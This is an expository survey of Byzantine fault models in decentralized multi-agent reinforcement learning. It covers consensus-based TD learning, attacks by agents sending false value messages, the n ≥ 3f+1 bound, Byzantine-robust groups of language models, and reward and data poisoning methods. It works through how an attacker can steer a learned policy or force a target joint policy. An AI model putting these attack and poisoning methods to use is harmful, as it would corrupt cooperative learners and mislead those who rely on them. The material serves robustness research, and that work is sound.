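# Byzantine fault models in multi-agent reinforcement learning: corrupted value messages versus corrupted rewards and data

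## What do the agents compute together, and what do they send each other?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and learns which behaviour brings the most reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning extends this to several agents whose actions jointly shape one environment. In its cooperative, fully decentralised form, the agents pursue a common goal, usually a high average of all their rewards, without a central server. Each agent sees only its own reward and exchanges numbers with its neighbours in a communication network. What the group learns depends on both the data each agent records and the messages it receives from neighbours, any of which may send false values. Either the data or the messages can be corrupted, and fault models differ in which kind of corruption they allow.

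Policy evaluation estimates the expected discounted reward that a fixed joint policy earns from each state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a joint policy consists of all the agents' policies. Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1, so earlier rewards count more than later ones.

### The networked decision process

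The usual formal setting is the networked multi-agent Markov decision process. *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) defined it as an extension of the single-agent model. All N agents observe a common state s from a finite set. Each agent chooses an action from its own set, and these choices form the joint action a. A transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′. Agent i then receives a reward rᵢ whose expected value depends on the state and every agent's action. A communication graph, which may change from step to step, determines which agents can exchange messages. Every agent also sees the joint action, so its reward is the only private part of its experience.

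Kar, Moura and Poor (2012) had described a similar arrangement in *QD-Learning*, using the example of temperature sensors spread through a building. The controller's task is to keep the average squared gap between measured and desired temperature small, but each sensor can observe only its own gap. Forwarding every reading to one computer would take energy and bandwidth that the sensors may lack.

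Once the joint policy is fixed, the actions drop out of the picture and the state moves according to probabilities P(s, s′). Write r̄ for the team average (r₁ + … + r_N)/N. The quantity that the agents want to know is the value function

V(s) = E[ r̄(0) + γ r̄(1) + γ² r̄(2) + … | the process starts in s ],

and it satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s) = Σ P(s, s′) [ R̄(s, s′) + γ V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and R̄(s, s′) is the expected team reward for that transition. Someone who knew all the probabilities and all the rewards could solve this as a system of linear equations. The agents know neither, so they have to learn from experience. (Zhang and colleagues themselves work with the long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. The communication scheme is the same, and most of the later work on faults uses the discounted form.)

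### Temporal-difference learning and its fixed point

It helps to begin with a single learner that can see the team reward. When there are many states, the learner does not store a separate value for each. It describes state s by a short feature vector φ(s) and approximates V(s) by the inner product φ(s)ᵀw, so that the parameter vector w is all it has to learn. Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves the estimate towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. In its simplest version, TD(0), the learner computes after each transition from s to s′ the error

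δ = r + γ φ(s′)ᵀw − φ(s)ᵀw

and then updates w ← w + α δ φ(s), where α is a small step size.

Multiplying out shows where this leads. The increment δ φ(s) equals φ(s)(γφ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀ w + r φ(s), which is linear in w. Its average over the stationary distribution, that is, over the long-run share of time the process spends in each state, is A w + b, with

A = E[ φ(s)(γφ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀ ] and b = E[ r φ(s) ].

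On average the parameters stop moving when A w + b = 0, so the fixed point is w* = −A⁻¹b. The inverse exists because A is negative definite. For any non-zero vector x, xᵀAx = γ E[(φ(s)ᵀx)(φ(s′)ᵀx)] − E[(φ(s)ᵀx)²]. Since s and s′ have the same stationary distribution, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives xᵀAx ≤ −(1−γ) E[(φ(s)ᵀx)²], which is negative if the features are linearly independent and every state keeps recurring. *Finite-Time Analysis of Distributed TD(0) with Linear Function Approximation* (Doan, Maguluri and Romberg, 2019) uses this inequality in its convergence proof, but defines A with the opposite sign. The inequality also explains why learning slows as γ approaches 1, because the pull towards the fixed point weakens.

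The fixed point is generally not the true value function. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1997 that its error is at most 1/(1−γ) times the error of the best linear approximation, a result that Doan and colleagues restate. When γ = 0.9, the error can be up to ten times as large. In theorems about learning the "correct" parameters, "correct" therefore usually refers to w*, and these theorems don't establish how well the features can describe the true values.

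### Why private rewards force the agents to communicate

Suppose each agent observes only its own reward. The matrix A depends on the features and the state transitions, which all agents share, so it is the same for every agent. The vector b differs between agents, and agent i can estimate only its own, bᵢ = E[rᵢ φ(s)]. If it learns alone, it converges to the fixed point −A⁻¹bᵢ, which represents the value of its private reward. The team's fixed point is −A⁻¹b̄, where b̄ is the average of the bᵢ. Because the formula is linear in b, this is the average of the private fixed points. The agents must therefore work together to average these vectors, since no agent has all of them.

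We use a small example throughout, in which four agents can all exchange messages with one another. The environment has a single state with feature 1, agents 1 to 4 receive constant rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the discount is 0.9. Then A = 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and bᵢ is the reward of agent i, so agents working alone would compute values of 10, 20, 30 and 40. The team's average reward is 2.5, which gives a value of 2.5/0.1 = 25. More data would not bring a lone agent closer to 25, because its error comes from missing the other agents' rewards, not from noise.

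How much the agents need the exchange depends on reward heterogeneity, the extent to which their private rewards differ from the average. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) measures it by the mean squared deviation, which is 1.25 in the example. At zero heterogeneity, every agent already receives the team reward and could evaluate the policy by itself.

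### The consensus step

In the standard algorithms, agents average their estimates as they learn rather than only at the end, so a usable team estimate is always available. This approach goes back to Kar and colleagues, who combined neighbours' estimates with newly observed local costs in one update rule and called the method "consensus + innovations". They used Q-learning, which seeks the best policy and stores one number for each state-action pair, and a remote controller chose the actions. Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to parametrised value functions and to agents that choose their own actions. Doan and colleagues then studied policy evaluation alone and proved how fast it converges. They credit Mathkar and Borkar (2017) with what was probably the earliest convergence proof for a distributed TD(0) of this type.

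One round, in the order that Zhang and colleagues use, runs as follows. Agent i makes a local TD step with its private reward,

w̃ᵢ = wᵢ + α ( rᵢ + γ φ(s′)ᵀwᵢ − φ(s)ᵀwᵢ ) φ(s),

and sends the result w̃ᵢ to its neighbours. It then performs the consensus step, in which it combines its own parameters with those its neighbours sent:

wᵢ ← Σⱼ c(i, j) w̃ⱼ,

where c(i, j) is the weight that agent i gives to agent j. The weight is zero if the two are not neighbours. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the division of labour in the same terms: the local steps alone are biased with respect to the team objective, and the consensus step compensates for the bias.

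In the example the local step reduces to w̃ᵢ = wᵢ + α(rᵢ − 0.1wᵢ). With α = 1, which is large but keeps the arithmetic legible, equal weights of 1/4 and all parameters starting at zero, the rounds look like this:

| Round | Messages of agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Every agent's estimate after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.25, 4.25, 5.25, 6.25 | 4.75 |
| 3 | 5.275, 6.275, 7.275, 8.275 | 6.775 |
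| 10 | 14.78, 15.78, 16.78, 17.78 | 16.28 |
| Limit | 23.5, 24.5, 25.5, 26.5 | 25 |

After k rounds the common estimate is 25(1 − 0.9ᵏ), which reaches 24.87 at round 50. Even at the limit, each agent's private reward moves its parameter away from 25 before averaging returns it, so with a fixed step size honest messages continue to differ by α times the difference in rewards.

Doan and colleagues reverse the two operations, so each agent first averages the parameters it holds and receives, then adds its own TD increment. In the example, the average over the four agents follows the same path (2.5, 4.75, 6.775 and so on), but the individual estimates now differ at the end of a round. They settle at about 23.6, 24.5, 25.5 and 26.4 with α = 1, and at 24.85, 24.95, 25.05 and 25.15 with α = 0.1. This disagreement persists with a constant step size but disappears if the step size shrinks towards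 zero.

In both versions the agents send each other parameter vectors, never rewards. Zhang and colleagues count this as a privacy advantage, since no agent has to disclose its reward function. The protection is limited, because the messages in round 1 of the table equal the rewards, and any neighbour who knows the step size and the starting point can infer this. For robustness, it matters more that a receiver cannot independently check what it gets. A parameter of 4 could reflect a high reward, but the receiver does not observe that reward.

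### What doubly stochastic weights contribute

The agents must all hold the same values, and those values must be correct. Hairi, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks*, call the first requirement consensus and the second convergence. Proofs often make a corresponding split. For example, *Consensus-based Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Random Access Network Optimization* (2025), an application to wireless channel access, writes each agent's error as its distance from the group average plus the average's distance from the target.

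The weights control both distances. Arrange them in a matrix C with one row per receiving agent. If each row sums to one, C is row stochastic and every agent forms a proper weighted average, which is enough for agreement on a well-connected network. If each column sums to one as well, C is doubly stochastic, and every agent then has the same total influence on the others. Under that condition the consensus step leaves the group average untouched: in (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j) w̃ⱼ the coefficient of w̃ⱼ is 1/N times the sum of column j, which is 1/N. What remains is the effect of the local steps, and since these are linear in the parameters the group average w̄ obeys

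w̄ ← w̄ + α ( r̄ + γ φ(s′)ᵀw̄ − φ(s)ᵀw̄ ) φ(s).

This is ordinary TD(0) with the team reward, as if one learner could see everything.

Row sums alone do not guarantee this. Suppose the four agents form a star, with agents 1, 2 and 3 each linked only to agent 4, and each agent takes the plain average of its own and its neighbours' parameters. Wu and colleagues use equal weights of this kind in their fault-free update. Agents 1, 2 and 3 each average two numbers and agent 4 averages four, so their long-run influences on the group are in the ratio 2:2:2:4. The effective reward is therefore 0.2·1 + 0.2·2 + 0.2·3 + 0.4·4 = 2.8. With shrinking step sizes, all four agents settle on the same value, 28, but it is the value of the wrong reward.

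Agents can fix this locally by using Metropolis weights, which Zhang and colleagues give as one suitable choice. These weights set c(i, j) = 1/(1 + the larger of the two agents' numbers of neighbours) for each link and give the remaining weight to the agent's own parameter. In the star, every link gets weight 1/4, agents 1 to 3 keep 3/4 for themselves, and the group returns to 25. Zhang and colleagues require the columns to sum to one only in expectation, which allows for random link failures. Doan and colleagues require it in every round, but let links change between rounds as long as the combined links from each block of a fixed number of rounds form a connected network.

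Under these conditions, Zhang and colleagues prove that every agent's parameters converge with probability one to the limit that TD(0) would reach if all rewards were visible to everyone. Doan and colleagues add rates for a running average of each agent's estimates. With a constant step size α, the bound on the squared error falls in proportion to 1/k towards a floor proportional to α. With step size 1/√(k+1), there is no floor and the bound falls roughly as ln k/√k. Both bounds worsen as γ approaches 1 and as information takes longer to spread through the network. The rates assume independent samples from the stationary distribution, which a single continuous run does not supply. The proof by Zhang and colleagues allows correlated samples but does not give a convergence rate.

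### The evaluation as part of a larger learner

Agents usually evaluate a policy to improve it. In actor-critic learning, an "actor" adjusts the policy and a "critic" evaluates it, and the scheme above is the critic. Zhang and colleagues show that agent i can compute the direction in which to improve its own policy from the gradient of the log-probability of its own action and the advantage of the joint action. The advantage is how much better the joint action is for the team than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Agent i knows the gradient, but the advantage depends on every agent's rewards, so it has to get the advantage from the shared estimates.

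An agent cannot use its own TD error in place of the team's. At the correct value of 25, agent 4 in the example computes 4 + 22.5 − 25 = 1.5 and agent 1 computes −1.5, although the team's error is zero. Agent 4 would conclude that the joint action had gone better than expected, and agent 1 that it had gone worse. In one of Zhang and colleagues' algorithms, the agents therefore learn and exchange a second set of parameters, which estimate the team-average reward for each state and joint action. Lee and Panagou do the same for discounted rewards. In such systems each message carries two vectors, and the agents apply a consensus step to both.

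The policy changes more slowly than the critic during learning. The ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's tends to zero, so the convergence analysis can treat the policy as fixed while the critic converges. Results on fixed-policy evaluation therefore carry over to the full learner, as do evaluation errors. Even without faults, the limiting policy update of Zhang and colleagues is biased whenever the linear features cannot represent the values or the team reward exactly. A false value in the shared parameters enters the update at the same point for every agent that has averaged it in.

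## What can a Byzantine agent do in these models?

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which studies how computer systems can survive a failed component that sends conflicting information to different parts of the system. The paper represents the components as generals camped around an enemy city who communicate only by messenger and must agree on one plan, although some of them are traitors. In the core version, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. Loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, but a traitor may do anything, including sending "attack" to one colleague and "retreat" to another.

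Traitors control the content of their messages but not the delivery. Every message arrives unaltered, and the receiver knows who sent it and can tell when one is missing. These assumptions rule out link attacks, which later authors treat as a separate fault. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so a broken sensor, a software bug and a hijacked machine can all count as traitors. A guarantee has to hold for the worst of them.

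### True data, false messages

Hairi and colleagues carry the idea over to policy evaluation. They take the networked decision process and add up to f Byzantine agents, who may send arbitrary information to their neighbours. Their pseudocode for such an agent has seven lines:

- The inputs are the initial state, the policy, the features, the step sizes and the initial parameters.
- Lines 1 and 2 open a loop over time steps and, inside it, a loop over the Byzantine agents.
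- In line 3 the agent draws its action from its prescribed policy for the current state.
- In line 4 it observes the next state and its own reward, both of them true.
- Line 5 closes the inner loop.
- In line 6 it sends "*" to its neighbours and receives their values. The asterisk stands for any value at all, and a footnote adds that each neighbour may get a different one.
- Line 7 closes the outer loop.

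An honest agent also combines the messages it receives and takes a TD step. The listing for a Byzantine agent omits both operations because the agent's stored parameters can affect others only through the messages it sends, and those messages can be anything.

Under line 3, Byzantine agents act as prescribed, so the process visits states with the same probabilities as in a fault-free run, and the honest agents' rewards are unaffected. The matrix A and the honest agents' vectors bᵢ are therefore still correct, and false values can enter only through the messages exchanged at the consensus step. Hairi and colleagues explicitly exclude data poisoning, which they define to include changes to an agent's own actions.

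They do handle two cruder kinds of misbehaviour. If a neighbour sends nothing, an honest agent fills in a default value, much as Lamport's lieutenants retreat when no order arrives. If a neighbour sends an implausibly large number, the honest agent removes that neighbour and lowers both n, the number of agents, and f by one. With the threshold that Hairi and colleagues suggest, the limit in the four-agent example is about 253 in either direction. The true values there lie between 10 and 40, so a Byzantine agent can send badly wrong values without being removed.

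### What a fault model has to settle

The term "arbitrary messages" leaves several details unspecified, including whether a Byzantine agent can send different messages to different neighbours in the same round (inconsistent sending). Hairi and colleagues allow this, and contrast it with a narrower "Byzantine broadcast" model, in which all neighbours receive the same value, and with central-server systems, in which each agent has only one recipient. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) studies an attacker that broadcasts the same values to all its neighbours.

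Suppose agent 4 in the four-agent example is Byzantine, the others use plain averaging, and the honest messages in round 1 are 1, 2 and 3. If agent 4 sends 100 to everyone, all three honest agents compute the same wrong value, 26.5. If it sends −100 to agent 1, 0 to agent 2 and 100 to agent 3, they compute −23.5, 1.5 and 26.5. On this fully connected network, an attacker that sends everyone the same message can corrupt the value but can't prevent agreement, while one that sends different messages can do both.

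Models also differ in what the attackers know and whether they coordinate. Wu and colleagues let them collude. Hairi and colleagues specify neither point in their definition, but this doesn't matter for a theorem whose proof holds for every possible message, because those include messages that colluders choose with full knowledge of everyone's parameters. Experiments cover far less, since each one tests particular attacks. Hairi and colleagues test a "Gaussian attack", in which the false parameters are random draws that require no knowledge, and a "Trim attack", in which the attacker crafts its parameters to shift the aggregate as much as it can. To craft them well, the attacker needs some idea of the honest agents' parameters, which it receives directly from every honest agent on a fully connected network.

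The papers also differ in where f applies. Hairi and colleagues count Byzantine agents across the whole network. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) allows at most H of them in each honest agent's neighbourhood, and Wu and colleagues also count per neighbourhood. The two counts coincide on a fully connected network, but on a sparse one the local count can allow many more attackers. For example, if every third agent in a ring of twelve is Byzantine, each honest agent has only one Byzantine neighbour. Yet a third of the network is Byzantine, and the honest agents are split into four pairs that can reach each other only through attackers.

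A local bound is therefore useless without a condition on the network. Figura, Lin and colleagues require a (2H+1)-robust graph. A graph is r-robust if, for any two disjoint non-empty groups of agents, at least one group has a member with at least r neighbours outside that group. Wu and colleagues instead consider the graph that remains after removing all Byzantine agents and a set number of incoming links at each honest agent. They require that some agent in this graph has a path to all the others, whichever links are removed.

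The honest agents in these papers don't know who is Byzantine, but the defences need a bound or estimate of how many agents are. In the algorithm of Hairi and colleagues, every agent knows f, an upper bound on the number of Byzantine agents. Wu and colleagues let each agent estimate how many of its neighbours are Byzantine and choose a trimming number at least that large. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the agent discards information from honest neighbours.

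### Why n is at least 3f + 1

Hairi and colleagues assume n ≥ 3f + 1 and call it standard. The condition goes back to Lamport and colleagues, who showed that no procedure works when one of three generals is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders. He must obey a loyal commander, so he has to attack whenever the commander tells him to. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A treacherous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat by sending them different orders.

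With four generals, the lieutenants can tell each other what they heard and take a majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants have the same three reports and so reach the same decision. Lamport and colleagues use a simulation argument to extend the three-general impossibility result to larger numbers. Suppose a procedure could handle m traitors among 3m generals. Three generals could then each simulate m of them. One traitor among the three would control only m simulated generals, so the procedure would solve the three-general case, which is impossible.

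The bound holds even if agents need only agree approximately on their value estimates, which are real numbers. Lamport and colleagues show that generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another, and within ten minutes of a loyal commander's chosen time, still need more than two-thirds of their number to be loyal.

The same argument applies to estimates. Suppose two honest agents hold 10 and 20 and must agree on a value within the range of the honest values. The Byzantine agent sends 10 to the first and 20 to the second. The first agent sees 10, 10 and 20, and it can't rule out that the agent holding 20 is Byzantine, in which case the only permissible answer is 10. By the same reasoning, the second agent must answer 20, so the two can't agree. If the attacker had to broadcast, both honest agents would see the same three numbers and could take the middle one, which always lies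 between 10 and 20. In a fully connected group, the need for a fourth agent therefore comes from the attacker's ability to send different values to different agents.

Lamport and colleagues prove that signatures also remove the bound, because a traitor can no longer misreport what somebody else said. Signatures would help less in policy evaluation, where the receiver of a signed parameter of 100 can verify who sent it but not whether the private reward behind it is real.

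The four-agent example with one Byzantine agent is the smallest case that satisfies n ≥ 3f + 1, but other theorems need larger groups. Wu and colleagues require the trimming number to be less than a third of the number of an agent's honest neighbours, not counting the agent itself. With one Byzantine agent, each honest agent then needs at least four honest neighbours, so a fully connected group needs six agents. Figura, Lin and colleagues require a 3-robust graph when H = 1. Five agents are enough for that, but four are not, because splitting four agents into two pairs leaves each with at most two neighbours outside its own pair.

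| Work | Messages to different neighbours | Byzantine agents' actions | Limit on their number | Smallest fully connected group with one of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamport and colleagues | May differ | No environment to act in | m in the whole group, n ≥ 3m + 1 | 4 |
| Wu and colleagues | Arbitrary; no explicit mention of inconsistent sending | Fixed policy | An upper estimate at each honest agent | 6 |
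| Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta | Identical | Serve the adversary's own objective | Exactly one | No defence proposed |
| Figura, Lin and colleagues | May differ | Arbitrary | H in each honest agent's neighbourhood | 5 |
| Hairi and colleagues | May differ | Fixed policy | f in the whole network, n ≥ 3f + 1 | 4 |

Wu and colleagues describe a broader attacker in their introduction than in their theorems. The introduction lists communication errors, data corruption and malicious attacks, models all of them as Byzantine, and adds that the attackers may inject false information into the environment. In the analysis, the only thing a Byzantine neighbour does is send an arbitrary vector. Every honest agent observes its true reward, and the states follow their true transition probabilities. The theorems still apply if someone corrupts a Byzantine agent's data, because that agent could already send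 any vector, but they don't cover an honest agent that receives a false reward.

### One constant message against plain averaging

Very little effort is needed to defeat the fault-free algorithm. Let agent 4 ignore its reward and all incoming messages, and send the same number c in every round. The other agents follow the standard scheme with equal weights. After the first round agents 1 to 3 share one estimate w, which changes as

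w ← ¾ [ w + αₖ (2 − 0.1w) ] + ¼ c,

where αₖ is the step size in round k. The 2 is the average of the three honest rewards, and the corresponding correct value is 20. Subtracting c from both sides gives the gap e = w − c:

e ← ¾ e + ¾ αₖ (2 − 0.1w).

Averaging removes a quarter of the gap in every round, however small the step size αₖ is. The rewards counteract this only in proportion to αₖ. As αₖ shrinks to zero, so does the gap, and all honest estimates converge to c, even if the rewards are a hundred times larger.

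For c = 100, the honest agents settle at 81.5 with a fixed step size of 1, at 97.7 with 0.1, and at 99.8 with 0.01. With a decreasing step size αₖ = 1/k, they are within about 0.25 of the attacker's number after 100 rounds. Smaller steps, which make the result more accurate in a fault-free network, here bring the honest agents closer to the attacker's number.

This happens because an agent that ignores incoming messages gives itself weight 1 and every other agent weight 0. The rows of the weight matrix still sum to one, but the columns of agents 1 to 3 now sum to ¾ and that of agent 4 to 1¾. The consensus step therefore no longer preserves the group average, so the effect of the small TD steps fades instead of accumulating, and the honest estimates move towards c. The same thing happens on any fixed network in which agent 4's messages can reach every honest agent, directly or through others.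 Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta cite the general result for linear consensus that, when a single malicious agent applies no consensus updates, the limit is that agent's value. If two such agents sent different constants to a fully connected group, they would pull the honest estimates to the midpoint. With several features, c is a vector, and a single attacker can impose any value function that the features can express.

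### An adversary with an objective of its own

A constant message corrupts the evaluation of one policy. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta asked whether a single agent could also make the others learn the policy it wants. They used an actor-critic algorithm by Zhang and colleagues, with discounted rewards, and changed it only by having the adversary skip the consensus step. The adversary makes its TD steps with rewards it chooses and sends the same resulting parameters to all its neighbours.

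In outline, their proof for a fixed policy is that the other agents don't influence the adversary, so it behaves like a lone learner and converges to the fixed point for its own reward. The disagreement among all agents tends to zero, so the others must converge to the same point. In the example, agent 4 would bring everyone to 40 by learning from its true reward of 4, or to −50 by learning from an invented reward of −5.

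The cooperative agents improve their policies using the shared estimates of the values and of the team-average reward. Under the attack, both estimates describe the adversary's reward, so the agents carry out every step correctly but improve their policies for the adversary's objective, up to the function approximation error. The constant-message attack could not do this as well because its fixed vector, unlike the adversary's learned estimates, does not adjust as the policies change.

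Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta also ran a simulation with five agents on a six-by-six grid. Each agent had a target cell and lost reward for its distance from the target and for collisions. All agents could communicate, and the cooperative ones used equal weights of 1/5. After 200 training episodes without an adversary, all five had learned near-optimal behaviour. When one agent attacked, it learned to reach its own target, and the other four performed poorly. They report only one task, and the agents used neural networks, which the proofs do not cover. The theorem does not depend on the simulation, though, and one successful attack is enough to show that plain averaging is fragile. The adversary also acts in its own interest, which goes beyond the message-only model of Hairi and colleagues, but the result for a fixed policy depends only on the adversary's messages.

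### When the messages are text

Researchers have recently applied the same fault model to groups of language models that answer questions together. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) connect several models in a network and let them exchange answers to problems with one correct solution. They count two kinds of agent as Byzantine. Adversarial agents may do anything, including sending inconsistent messages. Faulty agents follow the protocol but give wrong answers, for instance because the model is weak. These unintended errors count as faults because the correct answer is the same for every agent. In policy evaluation, by contrast, an agent with an unusual private reward is still honest, and its reward belongs in the average.

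Agents that exchange text cannot average the messages or discard the largest and smallest. In the method of Lee and colleagues, each agent uses its own model to score every answer it receives between 0 and 1. The agent drops up to F neighbours whose answers score below its own, where F is the assumed number of Byzantine neighbours, and rewrites its answer using the rest. This works only because the receiver can judge the content of a message, which the receiver of a value parameter cannot do. An earlier method, CP-WBFT, relied on the confidence each sender reported, but a Byzantine sender can report full confidence. In one test, four agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shared a network with three adversaries and worked on competition mathematics. The four had solved every problem alone. After communicating, they were right 10% of the time under CP-WBFT and 93% of the time under the new method.

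That group had seven members with F = 3, fewer than the ten required by n ≥ 3f + 1. This does not contradict the bound, because Lee and colleagues prove something weaker than agreement: after filtering, a reliable agent keeps at least one neighbour's answer, and every answer it keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. Whether high-scoring answers are correct depends on the scoring model, and an overconfident agent may reject good answers and stay wrong. The experiments used networks of seven or nine agents and one attack, in which adversaries replayed a weak model's answers with a false confidence of 1.0. They did not test an adversary that writes a persuasive wrong argument to get a high score.

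## How does poisoning of rewards or stored data work?

A poisoning attacker changes the data that the agents learn from, and it doesn't have to be one of the agents. It may sit between the environment and the learners, or have access to the files that store their experience. The learners are all honest, but they reach a wrong result because their data are false.

Suppose an attacker adds 4 to every reward that agent 4 receives in the four-agent example. The team average rises from 2.5 to 3.5, and the agents agree on a value of 35 instead of 25. An attacker who could change rewards without limit could make the agents agree on any value, so fault models usually restrict the attacker.

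One restriction limits the total size of the attacker's changes. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) also caps the change to any single reward, because an extreme value would look suspicious. Another restriction limits how many samples the attacker may change, but not by how much. It comes from robust statistics, where Huber's contamination model lets an adversary replace each sample, with probability ε, by any value. A small ε does not by itself prevent large errors. If the attacker replaces one in a hundred of agent 4's rewards with 1,004, that agent's average becomes 14 and the shared value becomes 50.

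### Attacks during learning and attacks on stored data

In online poisoning, the attacker alters feedback while the learner is still acting, so false rewards also influence which data the learner collects next. In offline poisoning, the attacker edits a finished dataset, and the learner then trains on it without further contact with the environment.

Attacks also differ in what they change. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) sorts earlier work into attacks on rewards, on actions before they take effect, and on the environment's transitions. In TD learning, false rewards affect only the vector b, while false states also affect the matrix A, so the learner misjudges which states follow which.

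An online attack can succeed while changing few rewards. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) considers learners whose total loss, compared with the best policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes T, so the share of episodes in which they choose inferior actions shrinks toward zero. The attacker picks a target policy, leaves the reward alone whenever the learner follows it, and otherwise changes the reward so that the target looks better. Once the learner has settled on the target, the attacker rarely has to intervene, so the total corruption also grows more slowly than T.

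In some environments, an attacker cannot make a target action look best by falsifying only the rewards of other actions. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features of a state and action, so the rewards of different actions depend on the same coefficients. For example, with one state and one feature, the feature might equal 1 for the best action and ½ for the target action. If the reward is 0.8 times the feature, the two actions earn 0.8 and 0.4. Any linear reward that leaves the target at 0.4 also leaves the other action at 0.8, so the attacker cannot reverse their order without changing the target's reward. A negative coefficient would reverse it, but the attacker would then have to falsify the reward every time the learner took the target action, and the total amount of falsification would grow in proportion to T.

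Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues test whether a linear model is vulnerable by solving a convex quadratic program. The program maximises the margin by which the target action beats all others in the states that the target policy visits, while keeping the target's own reward fixed. If the maximum margin is positive, an attacker can succeed against every learner of this kind with only small total changes to the rewards. Otherwise, at least one standard algorithm resists all such attacks, although nobody designed it to be robust. The result applies to the linear model and may not hold in a non-linear environment that the model only approximates.

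Xu and colleagues point out that an online attacker can keep the learner away from good states, so that it never finds out how a good policy performs. An offline attacker who falsifies only the rewards cannot do this, because the stored dataset still contains the good behaviour. Modern offline algorithms are also "pessimistic", meaning that they avoid policies the data do not support. Xu and colleagues therefore look for good and bad policies that are both covered by the data, and change the rewards so that the good policies look bad and the bad ones look good. They report that this does far more damage than flipping the signs of randomly chosen rewards, the attack used in several papers on robust offline learning to test their own defences.

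### Forcing a joint policy through a shared dataset

*Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who edits the rewards of several learners at once. The dataset records episodes of a Markov game in which each of n agents pursues its own reward. As in the networked setting, every agent sees the states, the joint actions and its own rewards, but here the agents exchange no messages and each independently computes a policy from the data. The attacker knows the whole dataset and may change any reward within the range −b to b.

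The attacker wants every agent to adopt its part of a target joint policy. Wu, McMahan and colleagues require each agent's target action to beat every alternative by at least a margin ι, in every state and at every step, whatever the other agents do. This makes the target a strict dominant-strategy equilibrium, so the attacker needs to assume only that agents will play such an equilibrium if there is one. Making the target a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by deviating alone, would not be enough under this assumption, because a game can have several Nash equilibria and the agents might settle on another.

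With a single state and a single step, the problem is as follows. Write r⁰ for the original rewards, r† for the poisoned ones, and R†ᵢ(a) for the average poisoned reward of agent i over all records of the joint action a. Let tᵢ be agent i's target action and a₋ᵢ a combination of actions by the others. The attacker solves

minimise Σ |r† − r⁰|

subject to R†ᵢ(tᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ R†ᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + ι for all i, all a₋ᵢ and all aᵢ ≠ tᵢ,

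and −b ≤ r† ≤ b.

This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

In a small example, two agents each choose A or B. Each earns 4 if both choose A, 3 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. The dataset contains each joint action once, and the attacker wants both agents to choose B with ι = 1. The table shows one agent's rewards and one way to achieve this with the least change to them. The other agent's table is the same.

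| Own action | Other agent plays A | Other agent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, changed to 1.5 | 0 |
| B | 0, changed to 2.5 | 3 |

Both agents choosing B is already a Nash equilibrium, since either would fall from 3 to 0 by switching alone. But B is not dominant, because when the other agent plays A, an agent gets 4 from A and 0 from B. B has to lead by 1 in that case too, so the attacker must raise the 0, lower the 4, or both, with absolute changes adding up to 5. When the other agent plays B, B already leads by 3, so those rewards need no change. The attack therefore changes rewards by 5 per agent and 10 in total, and the agents end up with a true reward of 3 each when they could have had 4.

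Poisoning only agent 1 would halve the poisoning required, but the attacker could not rely on agent 2 to choose B. Once B is dominant for agent 1, agent 2 does best by also choosing B, which gives it 3 instead of 0. However, agent 2 cannot work this out because it cannot see agent 1's rewards.

### Learners who allow for sampling error

Careful learners allow for error in the recorded averages. The attacker does not know their algorithm, so Wu, McMahan and colleagues assume only that each learner solves some game that is plausible given the data. A game is plausible if every mean reward lies within a distance ρ of its recorded average, with a similar allowance for the transition probabilities. The distance ρ shrinks as the number of records grows.

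The target must now be dominant in every plausible game, so its lowest plausible reward must exceed the highest plausible reward of each alternative by ι. This widens each required gap by 2ρ. In the example, ρ = 0.5 raises the total change the attacker must make to the rewards from 5 to 6 per agent for each record of a joint action. With ρ = 1.5 the total is 9, because the target's lead of 3 in the second column is no longer enough and the attacker must change the rewards there by 1 as well.

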